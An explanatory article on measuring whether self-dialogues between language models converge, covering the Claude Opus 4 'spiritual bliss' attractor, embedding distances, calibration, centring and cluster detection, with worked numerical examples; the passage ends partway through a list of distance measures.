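# Measuring whether open-ended conversations between language models converge

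## What it means for a conversation between models to converge

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Most people use these models as chat assistants, where a person writes one side of the conversation and the model writes the other. A second model can also take the person's place. When both sides are instances of the same model, the exchange is called a self-dialogue.

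An experimenter starts a conversation by writing an opening text, the seed, and giving it to one instance of the model. A script then passes each instance's reply to the other as though a user had typed it, until the conversation reaches a set length. Each message is a turn, and each complete conversation is a run. The model samples its words, picking each one at random from the probable candidates, so a single seed can produce many different runs.

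Many self-dialogues with no task to finish stop changing, and some arrive at the same theme from quite different openings. Researchers call both "convergence", although they are different findings and need different evidence.

### The Claude Opus 4 conversations

The subject became prominent in May 2025, when Anthropic published a system card, a report of a developer's tests of a model, for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had connected two instances of the model with minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom", and it counted words and emoji in 200 of the resulting conversations, each 30 turns long. Anthropic does not define a turn in its account of the experiment, so 30 turns could mean 30 messages or 30 pairs of messages.

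The sample transcripts open with greetings and questions about what it is like to be an AI. In 90–100% of interactions, the two instances soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training.

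*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) applies the 90% figure to the whole progression from philosophy through gratitude to symbols. Anthropic originally applied it only to the talk of consciousness, and for the later themes gave nothing more specific than "most".

A selection from Anthropic's counts:

| Word or emoji | Share of transcripts containing it | Average uses per transcript | Most uses in one transcript |
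|---|---|---|---|
| consciousness | 100% | 95.7 | 553 |
| every | 100% | 67.7 | 423 |
| dance | 99% | 60.0 | 531 |
| eternal | 99.5% | 53.8 | 342 |
| love | 95% | 52.8 | 411 |
| dizzy star (💫) | 65.5% | 29.5 | 511 |
| folded hands (🙏) | 42.5% | 13.1 | 136 |
| spiral (🌀) | 16.5% | 15.0 | 2,725 |

Counts like these are good evidence of a common vocabulary. "Eternal" occurs in 199 of the 200 transcripts, and few conversations on other subjects would use the word even once, let alone 54 times. The averages are less reliable. Spirals average 15.0 per transcript, but one transcript contains 2,725 of them, and the other 199 average about 1.4. "Every" ranks second among the words Anthropic listed, but it is common in any long English text, and Anthropic published no counts from ordinary chats for comparison.

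Totals also omit order. A transcript with 95 uses of "consciousness" may have them all in its first ten turns or spread evenly to the end, so the table cannot show that a run moved toward a particular state. It also cannot show that different openings lead to the same ending, because the 200 runs began in much the same way, with an open invitation that the instances tended to answer by asking each other about their experience as AIs. The card's evidence on other openings comes from separate tests that gave Claude Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. The model entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of those interactions. That rate is striking for conversations that began with, for instance, planning a darknet network, but it is well short of "most", and in that example the other party was an auditor, not a second Claude.

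### Comparing turns by meaning

A word count treats "gratitude" and "thankfulness" as unrelated. To compare texts by meaning, analysts use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A separate, much smaller model computes them, and it is trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Ko and Geiping used embeddings of 384 numbers, and *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings of 768.

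Such a list defines a direction in space, and the usual way to compare two texts is by the angle between their directions. For embeddings $a$ and $b$, the cosine distance is

$$D(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where $a \cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. Take embeddings of only two numbers. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the sum of products is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, and the texts count as nearly the same in meaning. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) the sum is 0 and the distance is 1. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) the distance is 0, since the formula ignores length and compares direction only.

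Embedding every turn of a run gives a sequence of points, called its trajectory. An analyst can then measure the distance between consecutive turns, or between the last turns of two runs. Maiti and colleagues note that embeddings catch paraphrases that word-matching misses, but may obscure small differences.

### Four questions in one word

The word "convergence" covers at least four questions, and a transcript can give a different answer to each.

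A run settles when its successive turns start to differ only slightly from one another and stay that way. An analyst can check this by looking at that run alone.

A run repeats itself when the same words or phrases return, exactly or nearly. Repetition and settling often occur together, but neither implies the other. Two speakers who discuss bread for thirty turns in fresh sentences have settled without repeating. If two very different messages alternate forever, the run repeats without settling, because each turn remains far from the one before it. Such cycles do occur, as in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, cited by Ko and Geiping, in which a model repeatedly paraphrased a text until the output fell into a stable cycle of two.

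Testing whether runs from different seeds end alike requires using several seeds on different subjects and comparing the endings, meaning the last turn or last few turns of each run. A single transcript cannot show this, however closely we read it.

One measure of convergence is the share of runs that reach a given ending. If 30 of 40 runs end in mutual thanks, the share is 0.75, but only for those seeds and settings. Anthropic's two results for Claude Opus 4, "most" after an open invitation and 13% after an assigned task, show how much the share can depend on the way a conversation begins.

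Published studies use the same terms to answer different questions. Maiti and colleagues connected two different base models, Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, which continue text and have not been trained as assistants. They started 50 runs from seed sentences taken from novels, news, Wikipedia, scientific papers and a chatbot. By manual inspection, they found that 35 of the runs "converged" within 25 turns of two messages each, meaning that the output fell into a repetitive loop. They also measured the distance between each message and the one before it. These distances show that the runs settle and repeat, but they don't measure whether the loop from a novel's first line resembles the loop from a news report.

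*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) comes closer to testing for shared endings but does not vary the opening. The study ran five self-dialogues of 60 messages for each of seven models, using the same kind of open-ended prompt and beginning each dialogue with "Hello!". Four of the seven models settled in the bliss state within the first half. The paper refers to endpoints "from different seeds", but these are repeat runs from one opening. This is good evidence that several developers' models go the same way from a greeting, but it does not show what they do from other openings, such as a question on tax law. Anthropic's own later replication, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports dominant topic, ending and time until repetition separately.

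### Six reference cases

An analyst can test what a measure detects by trying it on invented conversations for which the right answer is already known. Six such conversations are enough to distinguish the four questions. Suppose one seed is about baking bread and another is about tides.

- A *private loop* is one repeated sentence that depends on the seed. The bread run ends in "A good loaf takes time", again and again, and the tides run in "The water always comes back".
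- In a *fixed subject*, the wording stays new but the run never leaves the subject of its seed. After thirty turns the bread run has got from flour to oven temperatures, and the tides run from harbours to the orbit of the moon.
- *Wandering* takes a run from subject to subject without a halt. The bread run passes through yeast, brewing, beer duty and monasteries, and at turn 30 it is still moving.
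- A *shared theme* draws in runs from most seeds and holds them while the wording keeps changing. The bread run and the tides run both end with the speakers marvelling at their own connection, and no sentence occurs twice.
- A *shared loop* is the same phrase or symbol, repeated, from most seeds. Both runs end in an exchange of single star emoji.
- In a *shared manner*, each run keeps its own subject but all the runs come to handle it in the same way. Both turn into numbered plans that each speaker revises and hands back, one for a bakery and one for a sea wall.

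By construction, the answers are these:

| Case | Does one run settle? | Does it repeat its wording? | Do different seeds end alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private loop | yes | yes | no |
| Fixed subject | yes, in subject | no | no |
| Wandering | no | no | no |
| Shared theme | yes, in theme | no | yes, in theme |
| Shared loop | yes | yes | yes |
| Shared manner | yes | little | in manner, not in subject |

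A conversation can get stuck in a loop that no other conversation shares, and several conversations can end on the same theme without repeating phrases. Evidence that a model's conversations collapse into loops is therefore not evidence that they end in the same place, and counting repeated phrases may miss a shared ending.

Real transcripts resemble these cases. One run in Maiti and colleagues' paper begins with train stations at night, moves to coffee shops, and then keeps repeating "I like to go to the local", followed by one kind of shop after another. Some of their runs that never looped wandered, with sudden jumps to code or numerical data. In the Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two instances of GPT-5.2, started with an invitation such as "talk about anything", pass successive versions of a planning document back and forth. A commenter on the post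 tried GPT-4o in the same set-up and got a conversation that stayed on "stakeholder engagement" and repeated the same six steps about education in ever greater detail.

Ko and Geiping's design isolates the case of a shared manner. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics and subtracted each topic's average embedding before comparing endings, which removes much of what a debate is about and leaves more of how the model conducts it. The last turns of different models still fell into separate regions. Claude Haiku, for example, tended to comment on the debate itself.

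Claude Opus 4 doesn't fit into a single row. Its sample transcripts keep to a shared theme in new wording for most of their length, then shrink to a shared loop of folded hands and the word "silence". Two analysts could classify the same run differently if one counts the last ten turns as the ending and the other counts only the last turn.

### Attractors and basins

The term "attractor" comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems in which a fixed rule turns each state into the next, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$. An attractor is a state or set of states that draws in every trajectory starting near enough and that trajectories do not leave once they arrive. Its basin is the set of all starting states that lead to it.

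Repeatedly squaring a number gives a simple example of an attractor and its basin. Starting from 0.9, the sequence runs 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19, 0.03 and on towards 0. Starting from 1.1, it runs 1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.59 and grows without limit. Every starting number between −1 and 1 leads towards 0, so 0 is an attractor and those numbers are its basin. Both terms describe what happens from many starting points. Someone who has seen only the sequence from 0.9 knows that 0.9 lies in the basin, but not whether 1.1 does.

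Ko and Geiping write of "attractor-like basins" and state that they mean this as an analogy. Like Lopez-Sola and colleagues, they use "basin" for the region where runs end, whereas in mathematics it means the region where runs start. The term "basin share", meaning the proportion of runs that reach a given ending, follows the mathematical sense.

The analogy is loose in four ways. First, the state of a conversation is text, which has no built-in distance. An analyst must choose an embedding before "near enough" means anything, and another embedding may place different texts close together.

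The next turn is also random, so the same state can lead to different continuations. A seed therefore has some probability of reaching the ending, rather than lying inside or outside a basin. A model that has kept to one theme for twenty turns may still leave it at the twenty-first, so convergence means that the model seldom leaves the theme, not that it never does.

Memory also complicates the comparison with a textbook dynamical system, in which the present state determines what follows. A chat model usually receives the whole transcript, so two runs with identical last turns can continue differently because their histories differ. If the state is the full transcript, it grows at every turn and can never return to an earlier value. In the set-up of Maiti and colleagues, each model reads only the other's latest output, which is at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. This makes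 their loops easier to describe as a dynamical system but a poorer guide to conversations with memory.

Finally, an attractor is defined by long-run behavior, which nobody observes in a conversation. When Anthropic let the Claude Opus 4 instances end their conversation at will, they did so after about 7 turns, having discussed philosophy and expressed thanks, but typically before any bliss, emoji or silence. A study that stopped at turn 7 would have reported a different ending from one that stopped at turn 30. A commenter on the *funny attractor states* post raised the same difficulty about a Claude Opus 4.5 run in which one instance announced, near the end, that it had been a human facilitator all along. The other instance had answered with a question, so the conversation seemed to have settled there only because of the 30-turn limit. The post's author replied that they had seen this once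 and had not run many seeds.

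## Turning transcripts into data that can be compared

The choices an analyst makes before computing any distance affect the trajectory. The same transcript can appear to settle or keep changing depending on how much text each point represents, which model embeds that text, and what the analyst subtracts from the embeddings.

### How much text to embed

The simplest unit is a single turn. It shows most precisely when the subject changes, because a change at turn 12 appears at turn 12. But many turns contain little to embed. "Yes, exactly" has no subject of its own, and some late turns in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 transcripts were almost empty. Combining a question with its answer, or several recent turns, gives the embedding model more content.

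Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, embedded several views of the same runs. In many of these runs, a single model, gpt-4o-mini, repeatedly continued its own output. One view contained only the latest output, about 600 characters, and another contained the last three outputs. The main view contained the last 4,000 characters of the running text, or roughly six to seven steps. For runs in which two roles talked to each other, Kaplanski added separate views of each speaker and of the latest exchange.

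The trouble with longer windows is that they overlap. Suppose every turn concerns something entirely new, so that any two turns are at distance 1, and suppose a window's embedding is roughly the average of its turns' embeddings. Two windows of $w$ turns that start $k$ turns apart have $w-k$ turns in common, and the distance between them is

$$D = 1 - \frac{w-k}{w} = \frac{k}{w} \qquad (k \le w)$$

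This gives the correct value of 1 for neighbouring single turns, but 0.33 for neighbouring windows of three turns and 0.14 for windows of seven. The conversation is changing as fast as possible, but the seven-turn windows make it seem to barely change.

Comparing pairs of turns can hide a different kind of movement. If two unrelated messages alternate forever, every pair contains both, so under the same assumption the distance between neighbouring pairs is 0.

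The remedy is to compare only windows that share no text. Kaplanski's count of how often a run comes back near an earlier point leaves out steps three or fewer apart, which is enough for windows of three outputs but not for the 4,000-character view. If each output has 600 characters, two of those longer windows four steps apart still share about 1,600. Analysts also often recompute a measure on shuffled turns to see what it gives when the order carries no information. They should shuffle the turns before rebuilding the windows. If they shuffle finished windows instead, neighboring windows mostly stop sharing text, and even a wandering conversation will look more orderly than its shuffled copy.

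A window with a fixed number of characters also covers a varying number of turns. If turns shrink from paragraphs to single emoji, the last 4,000 characters may still be mostly paragraphs. Kaplanski largely avoided this by capping outputs at 120 tokens, or 160 in dialogues.

The choice of window can change a result considerably. In one experiment, Kaplanski inserted foreign text into runs with limited memory and counted how many jumped to a different cluster of similar texts and were still there at the end. With the largest insertion, about 16% did so when measured on a 4,000-character window, and 27% when measured on the last output alone. Kaplanski attributes the difference to the long window diluting a change confined to the final reply. The long window was the best of those tested for predicting which cluster a run would finish in, and the single output was the worst, though a window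 whose content changes slowly is bound to be easier to predict. Single turns are better for timing a change. For deciding what a run ended on, a window of several turns protects against one odd last message.

### What the embedding model contributes

Embedding models limit the length of their input. Kaplanski used text-embedding-3-small, which accepts 8,191 tokens, far more than any of these windows needed. Many smaller models accept only a few hundred tokens and drop the rest, so the embedding of a long turn covers only its opening. Openings tend to be the most formulaic part of a chat message ("What a thoughtful point"), so truncated turns may look more alike than whole ones.

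One way around the limit is to embed each sentence of a turn separately and average the embeddings. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) does this for texts of several sentences, giving more weight to the sentences closest to the average of the whole text. The weighting is mild. A sentence with a cosine of 0.9 to that average counts about 1.5 times as much as one with a cosine of 0.5.

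Embeddings respond to style as well as subject, so two turns may lie close together because both discuss bread, or because both are numbered lists of similar length. This is why Ko and Geiping could still separate the models' final turns after removing most of the debates' subject matter. An analyst can measure the effect of style and length by rewriting some turns in another style, cutting others to half their length, and checking how far the embeddings move. If a change of style moves a turn as far as a change of subject does, small distances in that embedding cannot show that two conversations have reached the same theme.

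### Crowded embeddings and calibration

Trained models crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so unrelated texts have a large positive cosine. If embeddings spread evenly in all directions, the cosine between two unrelated texts would be near 0, with typical deviations of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for embeddings of $d$ numbers, or 0.04 for 768 numbers.

For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at cosine distance 1. If both get a third entry of 3, as though every text shared a large component, they become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). Their cosine rises to 9/10 and their distance falls to 0.1, although the two texts differ exactly as before.

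The width and position of the cone depend on the model. Tacheny compared six embedding models on the STS Benchmark, a set of sentence pairs rated by people for similarity, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The models ranked the pairs almost equally well, but a cosine similarity near 0.8 corresponded to an average human rating of 0.763 for one model and 0.189 for another. With the second model, a cosine distance of 0.2 between neighbouring turns would not show that a conversation had settled, because barely related sentences are also that close.

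Tacheny leaves the embeddings unchanged and converts their cosines to the scale of human ratings. For each model, he fits an increasing function to 5,749 rated pairs. One of the three methods he tests, isotonic regression, assumes only that the function never decreases, and finds the step function with the smallest squared error.

Suppose five pairs have cosines of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and people rated their similarity 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The ratings should rise with the cosine, but the third is lower than the second, so isotonic regression replaces both with their average, giving 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. No rating is now lower than the one before it, so the procedure stops. A cosine of 0.80 from this model translates to a similarity of 0.3.

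Tacheny then tested the fitted functions on 1,379 new pairs. The error in the table is the average gap between the model's scores and the human ratings, computed over groups of pairs with similar scores. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher.

| Embedding model | Pairs with a raw cosine of at least 0.8 | Error before calibration | Error after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 0.042 | 0.039 |
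| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 0.087 | 0.014 |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 0.084 | 0.026 |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 0.220 | 0.022 |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 0.354 | 0.013 |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 0.359 | 0.022 |

The two other calibration methods, an S-shaped curve and a more flexible three-parameter curve, did about as well, so the benefit of calibrating hardly depends on the method.

Some measures don't need calibration. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) studied a model that repeatedly transformed its own text, using a calibrated similarity of about 0.65 as the threshold for "similar". He argued that raw cosines would lead to the same qualitative conclusions because calibration preserves the order of similarities. That is reasonable for his definitions, which rely on thresholds and on the largest distance in a group.

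Calibration can reverse a ranking based on averages. Suppose one run has two successive similarities of 0.70 and 0.90, and another has 0.80 and 0.85. The raw averages are 0.80 and 0.825, so the second run looks steadier. If we calibrate each similarity using the five-pair example above, the averages become 0.50 and 0.45, and the first run looks steadier. Studies that rank runs or models by average distance should check that the ranking stays the same after calibration.

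A calibrated score is only as reliable as the human ratings used to fit it. When Tacheny applied the fitted functions to two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, the scores no longer matched the human ratings, though the six models still agreed with one another. Nearly all the benchmark's test texts are single sentences, whereas a chatbot's turn can run to several paragraphs. A calibrated score of 0.8 between two such turns can be compared across embedding models, but it doesn't predict how people would rate them. Predicting that would require human ratings of pairs of turns.

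A reference point that takes less work to obtain is the typical distance between turns from unrelated conversations, computed with the same embedding model. If unrelated turns are 0.20 apart and neighbouring turns are 0.15 apart, neighbouring turns are only slightly closer together than unrelated ones.

### Subtracting the topic

Two debates about zoos will have similar embeddings whichever models take part, which is why Ko and Geiping subtracted each topic's average. As a formula:

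$$x_i = e_i - \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{j \in \text{topic } k} e_j$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of turn $i$, $n_k$ is the number of turns on topic $k$, and $x_i$ is the centred embedding used from then on. Centring makes the models easier to compare and removes much of the large shared component that makes raw cosines so high.

Subtracting the average removes not only the topic but anything else present in every turn of every model. If all the models were polite throughout, the centred data would contain no trace of politeness. A habit that all the models acquire late survives in part. If they all thank each other only in the last quarter of their turns, the average contains a quarter of the "thanks" component. Subtracting it leaves three quarters of the component in the late turns and minus a quarter in the early ones. Centred data can therefore show that models differ, but they are a poor basis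 for claiming that models have nothing in common.

Subtracting a run's average embedding can also make identical endings look different when the conversations leave their opening subjects, as open-ended self-dialogues often do. Suppose the first entry of an embedding stands for bread, the second for tides and the third for mutual thanks. The bread run spends half its turns at (1, 0, 0) and half at (0, 0, 1), while the tides run spends half at (0, 1, 0) and half at (0, 0, 1). Their endings are identical, so the cosine distance between them is 0. The bread run's average is (0.5, 0, 0.5), and subtracting it changes the ending to (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The same step changes the tides ending to (0, −0.5, 0.5). The cosine distance between the endings is now 0.5, because each contains a negative amount of its run's opening subject.

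If instead each run keeps its subject and the third entry stands for writing in numbered plans, the bread run goes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1) and the tides run from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1). Centring now helps:

| What the runs come to share | Distance between raw endings | Distance after subtracting each seed's average |
|---|---|---|
| A theme that replaces the opening subject | 0 | 0.5 |
| A manner, while each keeps its subject | 0.5 | 0 |

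An analyst looking for a shared theme should use the raw embeddings at first, or subtract a single average computed over all seeds, which reduces crowding and leaves identical endings identical. An analyst looking for a shared manner should subtract a separate average for each seed. Ko and Geiping's debates are closer to the second case, since the speakers have an assigned topic. But when a model such as Claude Haiku starts commenting on the debate itself, subtracting each topic's average may make its final turns look more varied across topics than they are.

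### Repeating the analysis with a second embedding model

The only way to check whether a result depends on the embedding model is to run the analysis again with another model, because calibration and centring do not show this. Any two of Tacheny's six models disagreed about which of two pairs was closer together in between 8.0% and 14.8% of comparisons. Applying an increasing function to a model's scores cannot remove these disagreements, because it leaves their order unchanged.

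Ko and Geiping repeated their measurements with a second embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, whose embeddings are twice as long as those of the first. One of their measures is how much closer two models' final turns are when the models debate each other than when each debates a copy of itself. Averaged over 17 pairs of models, the distance fell by 23.6% with the first embedding model, and their figures for the second average 26.5%. The pair of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano had the largest reduction with both embedding models, 68.0% with the first and 70.4% with the second.

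Individual values were less stable. The reduction for Qwen 3.5 and Grok 4.1 rose from 11.7% to 20.6%. For Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which were already slightly further apart when they debated each other, it went from −1.3% to −13.4%. The rerun supports the broad ranking of pairs but not the exact percentages. It is also a fairly weak test, because both embedding models come from the same family of sentence encoders.

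Kaplanski requires at least two of three embedding models to agree on a coarse result, such as whether the rate of return to earlier points is high, middling or low. Two of the three are the small and large versions of one OpenAI model, so a result could pass when only these closely related models agree. A model with different training would be a better check.

### Keeping the speakers apart

Neighbouring turns in a conversation come from different speakers, who can keep up different roles indefinitely. If one always asks short questions and the other always answers in a paragraph, each turn may differ greatly from the one before it even though neither speaker has changed its pattern in twenty turns. An analyst who compares only neighbouring turns would conclude that the conversation never settled.

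Comparing each turn with the same speaker's previous turn, two places back, solves this. The ratio of the two average distances is informative in its own right. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the cosine distance is half the square of the straight-line distance, which leads to the following values when the distances are small:

| Movement of the conversation | Same-speaker distance divided by neighbour distance |
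|---|---|
| Two fixed voices alternate | near 0 |
| Turns scatter around one place | near 1 |
| Each turn takes a step in a random direction | near 2 |
| All turns drift steadily in one direction | near 4 |

In steady drift, for instance, two steps cover twice the distance of one, so the squared distance is four times as large. Real conversations mix these patterns, so the ratio is best read alongside the two distances.

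In one of Kaplanski's dialogues, the instructions assign the roles of a curious user, who asks one short follow-up question at a time, and an assistant, who answers in two or three sentences. Kaplanski analyses the questions, the answers and the combined exchange separately, and reports that the measures can differ strongly between them. Roles may also develop in a self-dialogue that doesn't assign them, as when one instance keeps proposing and the other keeps approving.

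Comparisons of how conversations end also depend on who spoke last. With strict alternation, a run of 30 messages always ends with the second speaker and a run of 31 with the first, so comparing their last turns may measure a difference in role. Ko and Geiping average the two speakers' final turns for some of their measures, which avoids this problem but loses how far apart the speakers are. Two speakers who finish with nothing in common, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), have the same average as two who finish in complete agreement, both at (0.5, 0.5).

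### Why pictures of trajectories are not evidence

Papers on this subject usually include a map that shows each turn as a dot and each run as a line. Drawing one means reducing each turn's embedding from hundreds of numbers to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most and keeps the first two. In Kaplanski's data, those two accounted for 10% to 15% of the variation for short outputs and about 25% for longer windows, so the map leaves out most of the variation. Two turns can therefore share a spot on the map even though their full embeddings are far apart. For example, (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3) have a cosine distance of 1.8, but they land on the same spot if the third entry is dropped.

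Ko and Geiping measured how widely each model's turns were spread across the 20 topics, at the first turn and at the last. For Gemini Flash, the spread shrank to 0.60 of its initial value in the full 384 dimensions but grew to 5.7 times its initial value in the two-dimensional PCA map. The map therefore makes the model's debates appear to diverge, although they converged by the full measurement.

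The map also makes the models look more distinct than they are. Ko and Geiping divided the variation between models by the variation within each model. On the map this ratio was above 5 for all eight models, but in the full space it ranged from 0.51 to 4.10 and was below 1 for five of them. Even on the map, the models are less separated than they look. Grouping final turns by model gave a silhouette score of only 0.066. This score runs from −1 to 1 and compares a point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group.

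Another common method, t-SNE, arranges the points so that close neighbours stay close. It does not preserve larger distances, so a wide gap between two clusters may mean very little. Kaplanski uses t-SNE only for illustration and computes most measures on the first ten principal components.

Maps are still useful for spotting odd runs and choosing which transcripts to read. To compare several runs on one map, an analyst should fit the projection to all of them together, as Kaplanski does. A projection fitted to a single settled run magnifies small fluctuations until they fill the map, so the run looks as varied as one that covered ten subjects.

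## Measuring when and how fast one conversation settles

After embedding every turn of a run, an analyst can plot each turn's distance from a reference point. A run that looks settled when measured from one point can be moving steadily when measured from another.

### Four distances

Let $e_0$ be the embedding of the seed, $e_t$ the embedding of turn $t$, and $D$ the cosine distance. The step distance compares a turn with the one before it, and the seed distance compares it with the opening text:

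$$\text{step}_t = D(e_t, e_{t-1}) \qquad \text{seed}_t = D(e_t, e_0)$$

The centroid distance, $D(e_t, m)$, is the distance between a turn's embedding and $m$, the average embedding of the late turns. The dispersion of a group of turns is the largest distance between any turn's embedding and the group's average, so it is small when all the turns lie close together. Computing dispersion for successive windows of, say, five turns gives a fourth curve.

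| Curve | The run settles | The run drifts steadily | The run alternates between two messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step distance | falls, then stays low | stays level, sometimes low | stays high |
| Seed distance | rises, then levels off | keeps rising | jumps between two values |
| Centroid distance | falls early, then stays low | keeps falling until the late turns | stays level |
| Dispersion of windows | shrinks, then stays small | stays the same | stays the same |

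Slow drift can look like settling if we measure only step distance. Suppose each turn's embedding is rotated 10 degrees from the last, always in the same direction. Every step distance is only 1 − cos 10° = 0.015. But after nine turns the embedding is 90 degrees from the seed, a seed distance of 1, so the conversation has reached an unrelated subject. A settled conversation that keeps changing its wording may well have larger steps.

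Seed distance fails in the opposite case, when a run jumps to a new unrelated subject at every turn. Each message is about equally far from the seed, so the curve is flat from the first turn. The centroid curve is also flat for a run that alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1), because both messages are 0.29 from their average. An analyst therefore needs at least the step and seed curves.

If the seed is an empty invitation such as "talk about anything", its embedding is a poor reference point, and the first few turns work better. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) used the first ten rounds as a reference point for conversations with no set topic among three instances of a model. They ran five models three times each for 1,000 rounds, embedded each block of ten rounds as one text, and compared each block with the previous one and with the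 first. The distance from the first block rose early and then levelled off, averaging 0.192 over the last 500 rounds, which they interpret as staying close to the start.

Measuring in blocks of ten rounds doesn't show movement within a block, and the figure of 0.192 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Kong and colleagues compare it with Reddit discussions matched for topic and length, which moved further from their openings, by 0.140 on average. This supports their interpretation, although a Reddit thread usually has more than three authors, who don't share a model.

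### Keeping the late turns out of their own average

The centroid curve is biased. Each late turn is part of the late average, so it lies closer to that average than an earlier turn does, even in a run that never settles.

If every turn in a run is unrelated to every other, the distance between any two turns is 1. Each of the last five turns has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with the average of those five, so its distance from the average is 0.55. Every earlier turn is at distance 1 from that average. The curve therefore drops by almost half where the averaging window begins, even though the turns are still unrelated.

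The remedy is to compare each turn with an average that excludes it. Leaving out one late turn at a time gives the correct distance of 1 in this example. But in real conversations, neighbouring turns resemble each other even during drift, so a turn's neighbours can still move the average towards it. Leaving out every second turn is worse, because when two speakers strictly alternate, all the remaining turns come from one of them.

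For a run of 30 turns, it is safer to average turns 25 to 30 and measure only how far turns 1 to 24 are from that average. If the run settled at turn 15, turns 15 to 24 will all be about equally close to the average, but if it was drifting, the distance will still be falling at turn 24.

The same bias affects any comparison with a final text. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 rewrite each of 50 research abstracts ten times in succession. One of their charts shows how close each version is to the tenth. The curve must end at perfect agreement because its last point compares the tenth version with itself. Their main results avoid this problem by using the distance between consecutive versions.

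### Tacheny's cluster detection

The analyst must still decide where a settled stretch begins and ends on these curves. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops*, Tacheny gives a procedure for this that uses similarities calibrated to human ratings. Its three settings are a similarity threshold λ, a dispersion limit ρ and a patience κ. The procedure processes the steps of a run in order and builds up a cluster, which is a stretch of steps with similar content.

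1. Compare the new text with the one immediately before it. The similarity must be at least λ.
2. Add the new text to the cluster provisionally and recompute the cluster's average. The dispersion must stay below ρ.
3. If the text passes both tests, keep it in the cluster. If it fails either, count a violation and leave the text out as an outlier.
4. When the number of consecutive violations exceeds κ, close the cluster and start looking for the next one.

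Tacheny calls the average of a finished cluster its attractor, although it describes only one run.

The patience setting is stricter than it looks, because one stray message can cause two violations. Suppose κ = 2, and a conversation about bread contains one message about the weather. That message fails because it is unlike the one before it, and the next message fails for the same reason when it returns to bread. The stray message has used up both permitted violations, and two stray messages in a row would close the cluster.

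### One sentence rewritten and negated

Tacheny tested the procedure on a single sentence about the power of music to connect people. An 8-billion-parameter model, deepseek-r1:8b, processed the sentence 50 times, receiving only its own latest output each time. In one run, the model was told to make the sentence slightly more fluent "while preserving the meaning exactly". In the other, it was told to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Both runs used λ = 0.8 and κ = 2.

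| Measure | Rewriting | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous step | 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6, sometimes near 0 |
| Similarity to the seed | levels off near 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters with ρ = 0.1 | 5 | 0 |
| Clusters with ρ = 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Clusters with ρ = 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

The drop from five clusters to two and then one is weaker evidence of robust convergence than Tacheny takes it to be, because a run that drifted steadily in small steps would also divide into fewer clusters as the dispersion limit widened. The rewriting run's step similarities never fell below λ, so the dispersion limit alone determined where its clusters ended.

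Two other results are better signs of settling. The similarity to the seed stopped falling, and at the narrowest limit the last cluster lasted 18 steps, while the four before it lasted 3 to 8 steps. Tacheny also reports that dispersion decreased throughout, but the five values are 0.065, 0.040, 0.040, 0.097 and 0.080. These values are hard to compare because dispersion is a maximum, which tends to be larger for a cluster of 18 texts than for one of 3.

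At the widest limit, the single cluster runs from step 0 to step 50 and includes the seed, so the sentence was in the stable region from the start and stayed there. A model told to preserve the meaning of a sentence about music will keep producing sentences about music if it follows instructions, whether or not it has any tendency of its own to converge.

In the negation run, the procedure missed a theme. Within a few steps the model had moved from music to consciousness and the nature of reality. From about step 11 to step 38, its sentences mostly alternated between the claims that reality is objective and fixed and that it is subjective, before the topic changed to order and chaos. The procedure found no cluster at any limit, because each sentence contradicted the one before it and so failed the similarity test, though most people would say the conversation had settled on a theme. Comparing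 every second sentence might have detected the pattern.

The experiment shows that an instruction can strongly affect whether a run stops changing. With one seed and one run per instruction, it cannot show what either loop would do with a different seed, such as a sentence about tides. Testing for a tendency in the model itself would take many seeds, several runs of each, and an instruction that asks for neither sameness nor contradiction.

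### Fifty conversations between two base models

Maiti and colleagues came closer to that design with their 50 seeds and two base models that received no instructions at all. They tracked each run with four distances between consecutive messages:

- *Cosine distance* compares the embeddings of the two messages.
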